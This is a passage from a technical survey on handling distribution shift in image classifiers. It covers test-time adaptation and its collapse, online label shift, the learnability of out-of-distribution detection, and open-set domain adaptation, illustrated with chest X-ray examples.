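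Other label-free objectives have similar gaps. *Beyond Domain Alignment* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that matches the mean and spread of the new features to those of the training features while preserving the similarities between images. Suppose four classes have features at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and damage to the images reverses every sign. The means, spreads and similarities are unchanged, so the objective is already at its minimum, but the classifier gets every image wrong.

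### Training on a side task

Sun and colleagues' method, *test-time training*, updates the network on a second task whose labels are generated automatically. They rotate an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to predict the angle. Both tasks share the network's early layers, which feed one branch for predicting the angle and another for the main classification. Developers train both branches together before deployment.

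When a new image arrives, the standard version takes ten gradient steps on the shared layers to better predict that image's rotation. The main branch then classifies the image using the updated layers, and the system discards the update. The online version takes one step per image and keeps the updated layers for the next image.

On CIFAR-10-C, the online version had a lower error than a domain adaptation method based on the same side task for 13 of the 15 kinds of damage, even though that method had the whole unlabelled test set in advance. Sun and colleagues attribute this to domain adaptation needing features that suit both the old and new images, whereas the online version's features need to suit only the new ones. When they gradually increased the noise during the stream, the online version still beat the same network without updates.

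Whether the side task helps depends on how it relates to the main one. Write g_main and g_side for the gradients of the two losses. A small step of size η against g_side changes the main loss by about

−η (g_main · g_side)

The step therefore helps when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Nobody can check this for a deployment image, because g_main depends on the image's label, which is unknown. In tests on video frames, test-time training raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 22.4% and on ships from 66.7% to 77.8%, but made no difference for aeroplanes or cars. Sun and colleagues suggest that predicting rotation is a more meaningful task for some classes than others.

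A chest X-ray's orientation is obvious, but the features that reveal it may not help the classifier detect a faint shadow. However, the rotation loss does not directly reward a confident diagnosis, so it is less likely than Tent's loss to remove the classifier's uncertainty about a tuberculosis film.

### Tracking class frequencies

Online label shift is a narrower problem, in which only the class frequencies change. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of flu and hay fever, which have similar symptoms all year but are common in different seasons. The correction for a fixed batch can be applied to one patient at a time.

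The earlier classifier labels 90% of positives and 20% of negatives as "positive". A single "positive" prediction gives an estimated frequency of positives of (1 − 0.2)/0.7 = 1.14, and a single "negative" gives (0 − 0.2)/0.7 = −0.29. Neither is a possible frequency, but the estimates are right on average. If 48% of predictions are "positive", the mean estimate is 0.40, the same as for the batch.

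Wu and colleagues use these noisy estimates to work out which way to adjust the assumed class frequencies. After each patient they take a small step in that direction, and they reweight the next patient's probabilities accordingly. They measure the result by its *regret*:

regret = average error of the adapting classifier − average error of the best fixed classifier

The best fixed classifier is the single setting of the weights that someone would choose with hindsight, knowing how the frequencies changed over all T patients. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most L√(2/T), where L limits the size of each gradient. Over a long run, the adapting classifier therefore does almost as well as the best fixed one, or better, and a run 100 times as long makes the bound 10 times smaller. (The proof assumes that the error is a convex function of the weights, which their experiments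 support only approximately.)

This does not guarantee a low error. Suppose flu accounts for 90% of cases for half the year and 10% for the other half, another disease accounts for the rest, and some patients' symptoms fit both diseases equally well. Any fixed classifier misdiagnoses half of these patients. A classifier that changed its diagnosis with the season would misdiagnose only 10% of them, but one with zero regret could still misdiagnose half.

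*Dynamic regret* is a stricter measure that compares the classifier with the best choice at each moment. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) provides guarantees for class frequencies that keep changing. In *Online Label Shift*, Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023) achieve the best possible rate of dynamic regret without knowing in advance how much the frequencies will change. Accuracy often improved by 1 to 3% in their experiments. All these results assume that each class continues to look the same, so tuberculosis films would distort the estimates just as they do in a fixed batch.

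### Collapse and forgetting

Early tests of Tent restarted it from the original weights for each kind of damage. To see what happens without restarts, Press and colleagues built a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), with streams of 7.5 million damaged ImageNet pictures in which one kind of damage gradually gives way to another. They set the damage level so that an unadapted ResNet-50 would be about 34% accurate on the Easy streams, 17% on Medium and 2% on Hard.

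*Collapse* here means falling below the accuracy of the unadapted model. Tent collapsed on all three levels, with an accuracy of 3.9% on Easy. CoTTA also collapsed on all three, even though it restores a random 0.1% of the weights at every step as a safeguard. Recomputing the normalisation without an entropy step reached 42.6% on Easy and never collapsed, because it carries nothing over from one batch to the next.

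Press and colleagues then tried a very simple remedy, RDumb, which minimises entropy on selected inputs and resets the model to its original weights every 1,000 steps. It beat every earlier method they tested.

A classifier that collapses usually predicts only a few classes. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, tracked ten classes on a Hard stream in which all classes were equally common. An entropy-based method without resets predicted a variety of classes at first but eventually predicted none of the ten. A slight bias towards one class produces more training examples with that label, which strengthens the bias.

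A related problem is forgetting, which Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) measured in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* as the share of inputs that the original model classified correctly but the adapted model got wrong. In most of their experiments, this share kept rising as adaptation continued. Forgetting the old scanner may be harmless, as Sun and colleagues suggest, but it becomes a problem if the hospital starts using that scanner again.

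Many methods try to prevent both problems with a *teacher*, a second copy of the network whose predictions guide the copy being trained, the *student*. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student

The original weights directly make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000, by which time the student's mistakes have replaced them. Sójka and colleagues tested this with a simple loss that rewards agreement between teacher and student. Average accuracy was 27.3% after one pass through ImageNet-C, but 7.9% over 20 passes, below the unadapted model's 18.0%. With a teacher that never changed, it was 31.3%.

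### Small batches and batches of one class

Batch normalisation assumes that each batch is a fair sample. Suppose a feature averages 2 on pneumonia films and 0 on clear ones. In an evenly mixed batch the mean is 1, so centring puts pneumonia films at +1 and clear films at −1 on average. If every film in the batch shows pneumonia, the mean is 2 and centring moves them to an average of 0, which removes the evidence of pneumonia because all the films shared it. Such a batch could easily occur if films from one ward arrive together.

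Sójka and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10-C images by class to different degrees and found that even methods with an unchanging teacher did worse when images of the same class tended to arrive together. The effect can be small on ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes. When Lim and colleagues skewed its mix of classes over time, none of the methods they compared lost a full percentage point. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), a benchmark of ten methods, warns that inconsistent test settings in earlier studies make the methods hard to assess.

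The estimated mean is also noisy in small batches. The survey *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) found that Tent's results on CIFAR-10-C varied strongly with batch size from 1 to 16, and much less above 16. Sójka and colleagues found that reducing the batch from 64 images to 10 lowered the accuracy of recomputed normalisation on CCC from 27.3% to 22.5%.

Newer methods can avoid this problem. On ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings of ImageNet classes, *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) reports 43.5% accuracy with one image at a time and 43.6% with batches of 64. But the unadapted model already had 41.8%, so the gain is small.

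### What the methods of 2025 and 2026 achieve

Lim and colleagues reset the network only when collapse seems likely. Their method measures how heavily each batch's predictions concentrate on a few classes and compares this with a running average. If the concentration is above the average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, with more layers reset when the excess is larger. It also pulls important parameters back towards values from earlier in the stream, so a reset loses less of what the network had learned.

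The table gives accuracies on CCC with ResNet-50. The first six rows are from Press and colleagues, and the last three are from Lim and colleagues. The two groups' accuracies for the unadapted model differ by at most half a point. ROID, from 2024, continually blends the adapted weights with the original ones.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
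| Recomputed normalisation | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA (keeps weights near their original values) | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with periodic resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with Lim and colleagues' resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

Progress since 2023 has been modest on Easy and Medium but large on Hard, where accuracy has more than doubled. The best method is still wrong on more than three quarters of Hard inputs. Lim and colleagues chose their settings using a small part of a Hard stream, which may have improved their results most on Hard.

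Some recent methods still collapse. PALM (2025) had an accuracy of 1.6% on Easy. REM (2025), used with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, reached 66.2% on Easy and 58.0% on Medium. On Hard it fell to 11.0%, below the unadapted transformer's 14.8%. The choice of network matters as much as the choice of method here, since the transformer without any adaptation scored 54.9% on Easy, higher than every row in the table.

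Sójka and colleagues' frozen teacher is a simpler remedy. They added it to four existing methods and tested each on five long streams with two batch sizes. The original versions ended at least one point below the unadapted model in 21 of 40 tests, and the versions with a frozen teacher did so in 3. However, freezing the teacher slows adaptation. On repeated ImageNet-C with batches of 64, it reduced CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. On CCC with the same batch size, the four modified methods scored between 16.3% and 26.3%, below both the 27.3% from recomputing the normalisation and RDumb's 37.0%.

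### Deciding when to reset, retrain or ask for labels

A drift detector monitors a stream and raises an alarm when the stream's statistics change. Some classic detectors track the classifier's error rate, which requires labels, and in many applications labels arrive late. Others compare recent inputs or predictions with older ones. The alarm can trigger a reset or prompt engineers to collect new data and retrain the model.

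Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, uses the entropy of the predictions. If μ_H and σ_H are its running mean and standard deviation, the method resets the network when

|H − μ_H| / σ_H > k

On CCC-Medium streams of a million images, this raised average accuracy to 44.2%, from 41.6% with periodic resets. The gain was almost six percentage points when the damage changed fastest and half a point when it changed slowest. Accuracy depends on the threshold, falling from 44.2% at k = 2.5 to 42.8% at k = 3. Finding the best value requires labelled data.

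Lim and colleagues acknowledge that these alarms can be false, because predictions concentrated on a few classes may mean either that the network is collapsing or that the inputs really do belong to those classes. An outbreak of pneumonia, for example, could trigger a reset. They found that unnecessary resets did little harm and even improved accuracy in one test, so a false alarm does less harm here than when it sends a film to a radiologist. Unnecessary retraining would be more wasteful than an unnecessary reset.

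A reset only restores the old model. Neither a reset nor retraining on the network's own predictions can teach the network a new labelling rule or a new disease. Learning either requires labels, though perhaps not many. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation by Synergizing Active Learning and Model Selection* (2024) uses human labels for selected inputs both to train the network and to choose its settings. With Tent on CIFAR-10-C, this cut the error from 27.8% to 15.9% at a fixed batch size of 200, and from 35.9% to 16.4% when the batch size varied at random.

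## Can training data alone tell a detector what counts as unfamiliar?

Density estimation and one-class classification set their boundaries using familiar inputs alone, and researchers disagree about whether that can be enough.

On one view, a detector needs only a good model of familiar inputs. If the model captured exactly where those inputs lie, the detector could flag everything else without identifying it. Bishop's rule of flagging improbable inputs fits this view, and so does Lily Zhang and colleagues' argument that density models fail because they are inaccurate.

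On the other view, "unfamiliar" has no meaning until someone makes an assumption about the alternatives. A film of an unusually tall patient and a film showing tuberculosis may be equally improbable at the training hospital. Only the second needs to go to a radiologist, but nothing in the training films distinguishes the two. The likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion, since the training data determine only its denominator and the numerator depends on the alternative.

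### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, turned the question into one that has a provable answer. If a share α of deployment inputs is unfamiliar, a detector h has the error rate

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

For a detector that only separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, R_in is the false-alarm rate and R_out is the miss rate. A learning algorithm receives n familiar examples and picks a detector from a family, such as all neural networks of a certain size. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm's expected error comes within ε(n) of the best error in the family, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) must work for every combination of familiar distribution, unfamiliar distribution and α the designers want to allow.

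The first obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Early tuberculosis can look just like pneumonia, so some films could belong to either group. In a simple case, familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and unfamiliar ones between 0.5 and 1.5. Let α be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. A detector that accepts the overlap misses half of the unfamiliar inputs, so its error is α/2. One that flags the overlap raises false alarms on half of the familiar inputs, so its error is (1 − α)/2. Accepting is better if α is below ½, and flagging is better if it is above. The training data contain no information about α, so no algorithm can reliably pick the better detector.

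Fang and colleagues show that learning requires the following condition for every α:

min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

In the example, the right side is zero because accepting everything causes no false alarms and flagging everything causes no misses. The left side is ¼ when α is ½. They prove that overlap breaks the condition whenever the family contains detectors that can bring each error, taken separately, arbitrarily close to zero. If the designers allow for every combination of distributions, detection is unlearnable for any family that offers a real choice of detectors.

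Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. AUROC does not depend on α, so the unknown α is not the only problem. The earlier example, with familiar inputs on a bell curve centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones on a bell curve centred at 2, shows how this can happen if the second curve might instead be centred at −2. Ranking inputs by x is best when the centre is 2, with an AUROC of 0.92, but gets only 0.08 when the centre is −2. A density threshold gets 0.86 in both cases.

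That 0.86 is a respectable score. "Unlearnable" means that no amount of familiar data guarantees the best achievable result, but detectors can still be useful.

Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that detection can remain unlearnable even if no input could belong to both groups. Their result covers families with a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that a family can divide into "familiar" and "unfamiliar" in every possible way. Ordinary neural networks of a fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension, which in supervised learning normally implies that learning is possible.

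Fang and colleagues conjectured that such a family would be enough if it always contained a perfect detector. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved this with a family in which each detector accepts every point between 0 and 1 except one. If all the unfamiliar inputs fall on a single point, the detector that rejects that point makes no mistakes, but familiar examples do not reveal which point it is.

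They also show that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α), however much familiar data it collects. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, that limit is 0.99%, barely below the 1% error of a detector that never flags anything.

### Which assumptions restore learning

Fang and colleagues find that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, a large enough neural network can learn to tell them apart if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition. A detector could accept every image in its training set and flag all others, and with enough data its false-alarm rate would be low. But the number of possible 32 by 32 pixel colour images has about 7,400 digits, so this guarantee has no practical value.

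A more useful theorem covers a limited list of possible familiar distributions. If the input space is bounded, detection is then learnable if and only if, for each familiar distribution, a single detector comes close to both the lowest possible false-alarm rate and the lowest possible miss rate against every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. Enough training data can identify the familiar distribution, but if different unfamiliar distributions require different detectors, the data cannot help to choose between them.

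Garov and Chaudhuri give more concrete assumptions, all of which also require that familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap:

| Additional assumption | Detector that works | Can designers fix the sample size in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No |
| A known minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Accept inputs within that distance of a training example | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
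| The density of unfamiliar inputs changes gradually | Accept inputs within a small distance of a training example | Yes, under the same condition |
| The density of familiar inputs changes gradually | Accept regions with a high estimated density | Yes, under the same condition |
| Familiar inputs have a density and fill a region without dents or holes | Accept everything between the training examples | No |

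Gradual change in the density helps because a density that reaches zero at the border must already be low nearby, so few inputs fall where mistakes are likely. The last row requires a density because, without one, familiar inputs could lie almost entirely on the edge of a disc. The area between any finite set of examples would then leave out nearly all of the edge, and the detector would flag most new familiar inputs.

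The fourth row is the best theoretical support for the first view. The designers need to know how quickly the density of familiar inputs can change, but all they need to know about unfamiliar inputs is that they do not overlap with familiar ones. This lack of overlap is still an assumption about tuberculosis, and an archive without tuberculosis films cannot confirm it. So training data alone are not enough in general, but the missing information can be fairly modest. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

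### Detectors that reuse a trained classifier

Many practical detectors get their extra information from the labels used to train a classifier. For example, a classifier trained to distinguish pneumonia from effusion has learned something about which details of a chest X-ray matter.

The simplest method is *maximum softmax probability*, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline. The classifier computes a logit z_c for each class and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

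p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The novelty score is one minus the largest probability:

S(x) = 1 − max_c p_c

The exponential turns modest differences between logits into high confidence. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 94%, and doubling them raises it to 99.7%. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The AUROC for detecting the noise was still 0.90, because real digits usually got higher confidence. The AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from photographs of scenes was 0.95. The confidence score can therefore rank inputs well even when it is misleading as a probability.

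Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the classifier's features instead. An unfamiliar input can get high confidence simply by lying far from the boundary between two classes, even if it is also far from every training example. Their method computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The novelty score is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class:

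S(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the feature vector of input x. The inverse covariance scales distances relative to normal variation. For example, two uncorrelated features might have standard deviations of 0.1 and 2 among familiar films. A difference of 1 would then add 100 to the score along the first feature and 0.25 along the second. This method is density estimation on features, with one bell curve per class.

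For a network trained on CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues' method caught 90.9% of unfamiliar scene photographs at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 45.6% for ODIN, an earlier method based on the classifier's confidence. The distance formula accounts for only part of this performance. In a test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the formula alone caught 54.5% of the house numbers, while the full method caught 96.4%. The full method also makes a small change to each image before scoring it and combines distances from several layers, using weights fitted on validation samples.

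### What the classifier had no reason to learn

Li and colleagues argue that these detectors measure the wrong things. Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an input's features are, and softmax probability measures how uncertain the classifier is about the label, but neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

The simplest demonstration uses a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified these with 95% accuracy, but Mahalanobis distance detected photographs of dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two largely overlapped. Similarly, a classifier trained on pneumonia and effusion need not learn whatever distinguishes tuberculosis from pneumonia.

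To measure how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained an *oracle*, a linear classifier that learns from both familiar and unfamiliar features and is then tested on new examples. No real detector has this advantage, yet the oracle still could not cleanly separate ImageNet photographs from photographs of new classes in the ImageNet-OOD data set. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate the two sets better.

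Even features that contain the necessary information can be hard to use. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and kept whichever number gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding the right components required unfamiliar examples, and the choice did not transfer to other datasets. With one network, the best 32 components for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on pictures of textures and on pictures of plants and animals.

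The choice of features can greatly affect how well a detector works. Suppose a network computes 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar inputs differ only by a shift of 3 in one of them. A detector that uses only that feature has an AUROC of 0.98. A detector that uses Mahalanobis distance, which adds up the squared deviations of all 100 features, has an AUROC of about 0.67 because ordinary variation in the other 99 hides most of the shift.

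*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) proves that when unfamiliar inputs are a shifted copy of the familiar ones, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance depends on the size of the shift relative to the variation among familiar inputs, whatever the shift's direction. Someone who knew the direction could detect them better, but familiar data alone do not reveal it.

Confidence scores can fail because some familiar inputs are ambiguous, such as an ImageNet photograph that contains several labelled objects. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of only around 0.6 for distinguishing such photographs from images of new classes. Confidence scores can also fail because unfamiliar inputs get confident labels. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with about as much confidence as it labelled real trucks.

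Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models on three unfamiliar data sets. At a 5% false-alarm rate, maximum softmax probability missed 66.5% of unfamiliar images on average, and three other scores based on the logits each missed more than 60%. Individual results varied widely across models and data sets, from about 31% to 86%.

The problem also remains if we measure the model's uncertainty about its parameters, for example by checking whether several separately trained networks agree. Adding training data of familiar kinds reduces this uncertainty, but it does not make tuberculosis any less likely to appear. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, detection got worse as the training set grew.

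This evidence counts strongly against relying on features learned only to separate the familiar classes. It counts less strongly against the first view as a whole, because dogs and cats look different even when one network's features do not capture the difference. The contrastive method CSI learned useful features without class labels, and broader training data improve the features further.

### Training on examples of outliers

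If a detector needs information about the alternatives, the obvious reply is to show it some. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich's *outlier exposure* trains the classifier on a second collection of images from outside its classes, adding a term to the usual loss:

average loss(x, y) + a × average loss(x′, uniform)

The first average covers familiar images x with their labels y, and the second covers outliers x′. "Uniform" means an equal probability for every class, and a weights the second term. With three classes, the classifier learns to assign each class a probability of one third when the input is an outlier, so its confidence becomes a better novelty score.

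Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, with outliers taken from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Detection improved on most of the data sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy fell by more than 10% on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered images of familiar classes, and it also fell on unaltered ones. Training a classifier to be unsure about a wide range of images can evidently make it less accurate when familiar classes change in ways it should tolerate.

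A separate "anything else" class has a similar weakness, though it seems more direct. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

In the bell-curve example, this is like showing the detector only the unfamiliar inputs centred at 2. It learns to rank inputs by x, so it detects that group better but does far worse than guessing on the group centred at −2. Examples of outliers therefore help to the extent that future outliers resemble them. A hospital that anticipated tuberculosis could add tuberculosis films as outliers, but it could just as well use them to train the classifier to recognise the disease.

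### Two audits of how researchers measure detection

All these comparisons depend on benchmarks that correctly separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Balachandran found a benchmark that separated them incorrectly while testing a detector on scanned documents. The detector switches off parts of a network and measures how the network's internal representation changes. Its AUROC was 0.326, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

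Memos, the class meant to be unfamiliar, were in the training data. The detector correctly treated them as familiar, but the benchmark counted this as a failure. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911. The AUROC for plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937, higher than that of the more elaborate detector.

Balachandran turned the symptoms into a test for this error. The test checks for a class that a classifier with labels can separate almost perfectly from the rest but that detectors without labels can hardly detect. In controlled trials it caught 18 of 20 deliberate errors and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 correct set-ups. Across 24 standard pairs of image data sets it flagged only one, a pair that is hard for other reasons. The error therefore does not seem to be widespread in published image results.

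The second audit found a subtler and apparently more common problem. Researchers often fit part of a detector on examples from an outlier data set and then test it on other images from the same set. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, point out that such a detector may learn to recognise that data set rather than novelty. If most of the outliers were striped fabrics that resemble zebras, for example, a detector could do well just by flagging anything near the zebra class.

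They measured the effect by fitting detectors on all but one outlier data set and testing them on the one left out. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with those from the usual procedure, averaged over 11 ImageNet networks and 6 CIFAR-100 networks. The score in the first row combines distances to the class averages and needs no outliers.

| Detector | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, new outlier set | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, new outlier set |
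|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with nothing fitted to outliers | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Linear combination of 13 summary scores | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Small neural network on the same 13 scores | 0.934 | 0.898 | 0.876 | 0.798 |
| Linear combination of all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, the last detector seems to improve on the first by almost 10 points, but only about a quarter of that gain remains on a new outlier set. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of almost 14 points becomes a loss of 6. The ImageNet result shows that outlier examples can improve a detector's performance on new outliers, though much less than the usual test suggests.

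Lee and Kang explain the gap geometrically. Each outlier data set is shifted from the familiar data by some distance in some direction, and a linear detector learns the direction of the outliers used to fit it. If a new set lies at an angle θ to that direction, the detector detects only a fraction cos θ of its shift. With a shift of 3 standard deviations and an angle of 60 degrees, the detectable shift falls to 1.5 and the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.86. Across 274 combinations of network and input features, the predicted and measured gaps had a rank correlation of 0.97.

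Performance drops much less on new outliers when a detector's inputs don't reveal which class an outlier resembles. Lee and Kang gave one detector the distances to all class averages in a fixed order and another the same distances sorted by size. On ImageNet, where each detector had 13 fitted parameters, AUROC on a new outlier set fell by 11 points for the first detector and only 2 for the second.

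Tuning a single constant on the data set reserved for tuning did not measurably inflate scores on either benchmark. A hospital that fits anything more complex to films of known outliers should test it on a disease left out of the fitting.

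## Can a harmless change be told apart from a new class?

A film from the new hospital can get a higher novelty score because the scanner is different or because the patient has tuberculosis, but only tuberculosis is a class the classifier has no label for.

Harmless changes and new classes often appear together. Wald and Saria (2023), in *Birds of an Odd Feather*, describe a tool at a Michigan hospital that predicted which patients were at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening complication. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic it began to raise too many alarms, and the hospital turned it off. COVID-19 patients were a new group, but the other patients had changed too, because at first only people with urgent needs came in.

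### Detectors that mistake a new style for a new class

Oza, Nguyen and Patel (2020), in *Multiple Class Novelty Detection Under Data Distribution Shift*, showed the confusion with handwritten digits. They trained a detector on the digits 0 to 4 from the MNIST collection and treated 5 to 9 as new. Its AUROC was 0.81 on MNIST but only 0.63 on USPS, another digit collection. On USPS the scores of known and new digits moved in the same direction, so a threshold chosen on MNIST would flag many familiar digits.

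Larger tests by Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023), in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, found bigger drops. One detector they tested, RD4AD, uses a pretrained network to compute features of an image and a second network that learns to reproduce those features for familiar images. The novelty score is high when the second network reproduces them badly. With one MNIST digit as the familiar class and the other nine as new, RD4AD had an average AUROC of 0.989. On MNIST-M, which shows the same kinds of digits over patches of colour, it had 0.581. Familiar and new digits were all coloured in that test, so the detector had lost most of its ability to rank new digits above familiar ones, and a different threshold would not have helped.

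The damage depends on the size of the change. RD4AD's AUROC was 0.986 on the original photographs of factory products, and it stayed at 0.90 or above when Cao and colleagues moderately altered their brightness, contrast, sharpness or noise. It fell from 0.815 to between 0.55 and 0.61 in a test that moved from photographs of animals and objects to paintings, cartoons and sketches.

Qu, Fu and Fan (2025), in *Subject Information Extraction for Novelty Detection with Domain Shifts*, trained detectors on nine of the ten digits over blue, yellow and white backgrounds, then tested them with a green background, treating the tenth digit as new. The best existing detector had an average AUROC of 0.694. Another, ALAD, had 0.179, so it usually rated familiar digits as more novel than the new one. On pictures of kitchen utensils in seven styles, most of the detectors were no better than guessing.

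### Making a detector ignore style

Oza and colleagues tried domain-adversarial training, which makes the features of two collections hard to tell apart. Their baseline classifier used its maximum softmax probability to detect new digits. Adversarial training raised the average AUROC across four pairs of digit collections from 0.620 to 0.776.

It helped much less with photographs of office objects from a shopping site, a webcam and a better camera. The average over six pairs rose from 0.753 to 0.762, and detection got worse on three of the six. (The paper prints the first average as 0.737, but its six results average 0.753.) The same paper's more elaborate method, which also learns to redraw each image in the style of either collection, reached 0.921 on digits and 0.877 on office objects.

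These gains came in a favourable setting, where the unlabelled deployment images used in training contained only known classes. To prepare such a batch, a hospital would first have to remove the tuberculosis films, but it needs the detector to find them. If the films stayed in, adversarial training could erase the features that distinguish them from the known classes.

Cao and colleagues' own method, GNL, needs no deployment data for training. It trains RD4AD to compute similar features for an image and for artificially altered copies of it. When a new image arrives, GNL also adjusts the image's feature statistics towards those of a random training image. This raised the AUROC on coloured digits from 0.581 to 0.709 but lowered it on ordinary digits from 0.989 to 0.969. On factory photographs with the strongest changes in contrast, GNL kept an AUROC of about 0.90, while the AUROC of the competing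 methods fell by roughly a third.

GNL depends on choosing which alterations are harmless. Cao and colleagues left out slanting and shifting the image because these could turn a normal product into an abnormal one. A team working with X-rays would have to make similar choices, and an alteration that imitated the effect of a new scanner might also look like a disease.

Qu and colleagues tried to separate the subject of an image from its background. Their network turns each image into two lists of numbers, one for the subject and one for the background. Training minimizes the information the lists share while still allowing the image to be reconstructed. A kernel density estimate scores only the subject list. The method's average AUROC was 0.823 on green backgrounds, compared with 0.694 for the best competitor, and 0.700 on kitchen utensils, compared with 0.611 for GNL.

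Even if the lists are independent, either one could describe the digit and the other the colour. Qu and colleagues therefore give the network the number of backgrounds in the training data and push the background list to form that many clusters. They assume the subjects form a different number of clusters. With nine digits and nine colours, the number of clusters would not show which list was which.

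All three groups supplied some information about which changes were harmless. A batch of deployment data might make this information unnecessary, since it contains examples of the new class even if nobody has labelled them.

### Comparing two samples when the known classes stay the same

*Open-set domain adaptation* is the task of using labelled training data and an unlabelled deployment batch to classify the known classes and detect new ones. If α is the share of deployment inputs that belong to a new class, then

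p_deploy(x) = (1 − α) p_known(x) + α p_new(x)

The designers can estimate the left side from the batch, but they cannot observe the two parts on the right separately.

In 2010 Blanchard, Lee and Scott studied the case in which the known classes have not changed at all, which they called semi-supervised novelty detection. In that case p_known equals p_train, and dividing by it gives

p_deploy(x) / p_train(x) = (1 − α) + α p_new(x) / p_train(x)

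The left side increases with p_new/p_train, the ratio the best possible detector uses. A deployment batch therefore lets a detector rank inputs by that ratio without any labelled examples of the new class.

Suppose 70% of the training hospital's films look clear, 20% look like pneumonia and 10% look like effusion. At the new hospital the shares are 63%, 28% and 9%. The ratio of new share to old is 0.9 for the clear-looking and effusion-looking films and 1.4 for the pneumonia-looking ones. If tuberculosis never looks clear, the lowest ratio equals 1 − α, so tuberculosis makes up 10% of the new hospital's films. Of the 28% that look like pneumonia, known diseases account for 0.9 × 20% = 18 percentage points. The other 10 points must be tuberculosis, so about 36% of the pneumonia-looking films show it.

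This calculation works only if the new class is not itself a mixture of the training distribution and something else, a condition called irreducibility. If a fifth of tuberculosis films looked exactly like a random selection of familiar films, the comparison would count that fifth as familiar.

Designers can train a discriminator to tell the two samples apart, as they do to estimate importance weights. The films it most confidently assigns to the new hospital are the best candidates for the new class.

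### Allowing the class frequencies to change

The figures in this example have another explanation. Pneumonia might simply have become more common, with no tuberculosis at all.

Garg and colleagues addressed this problem in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022), assuming label shift among the known classes. Under that assumption, one condition that makes the new class identifiable is *strong positivity*, which means that each known class has some inputs that never occur in the other known classes or the new class. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria restate this condition in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025).

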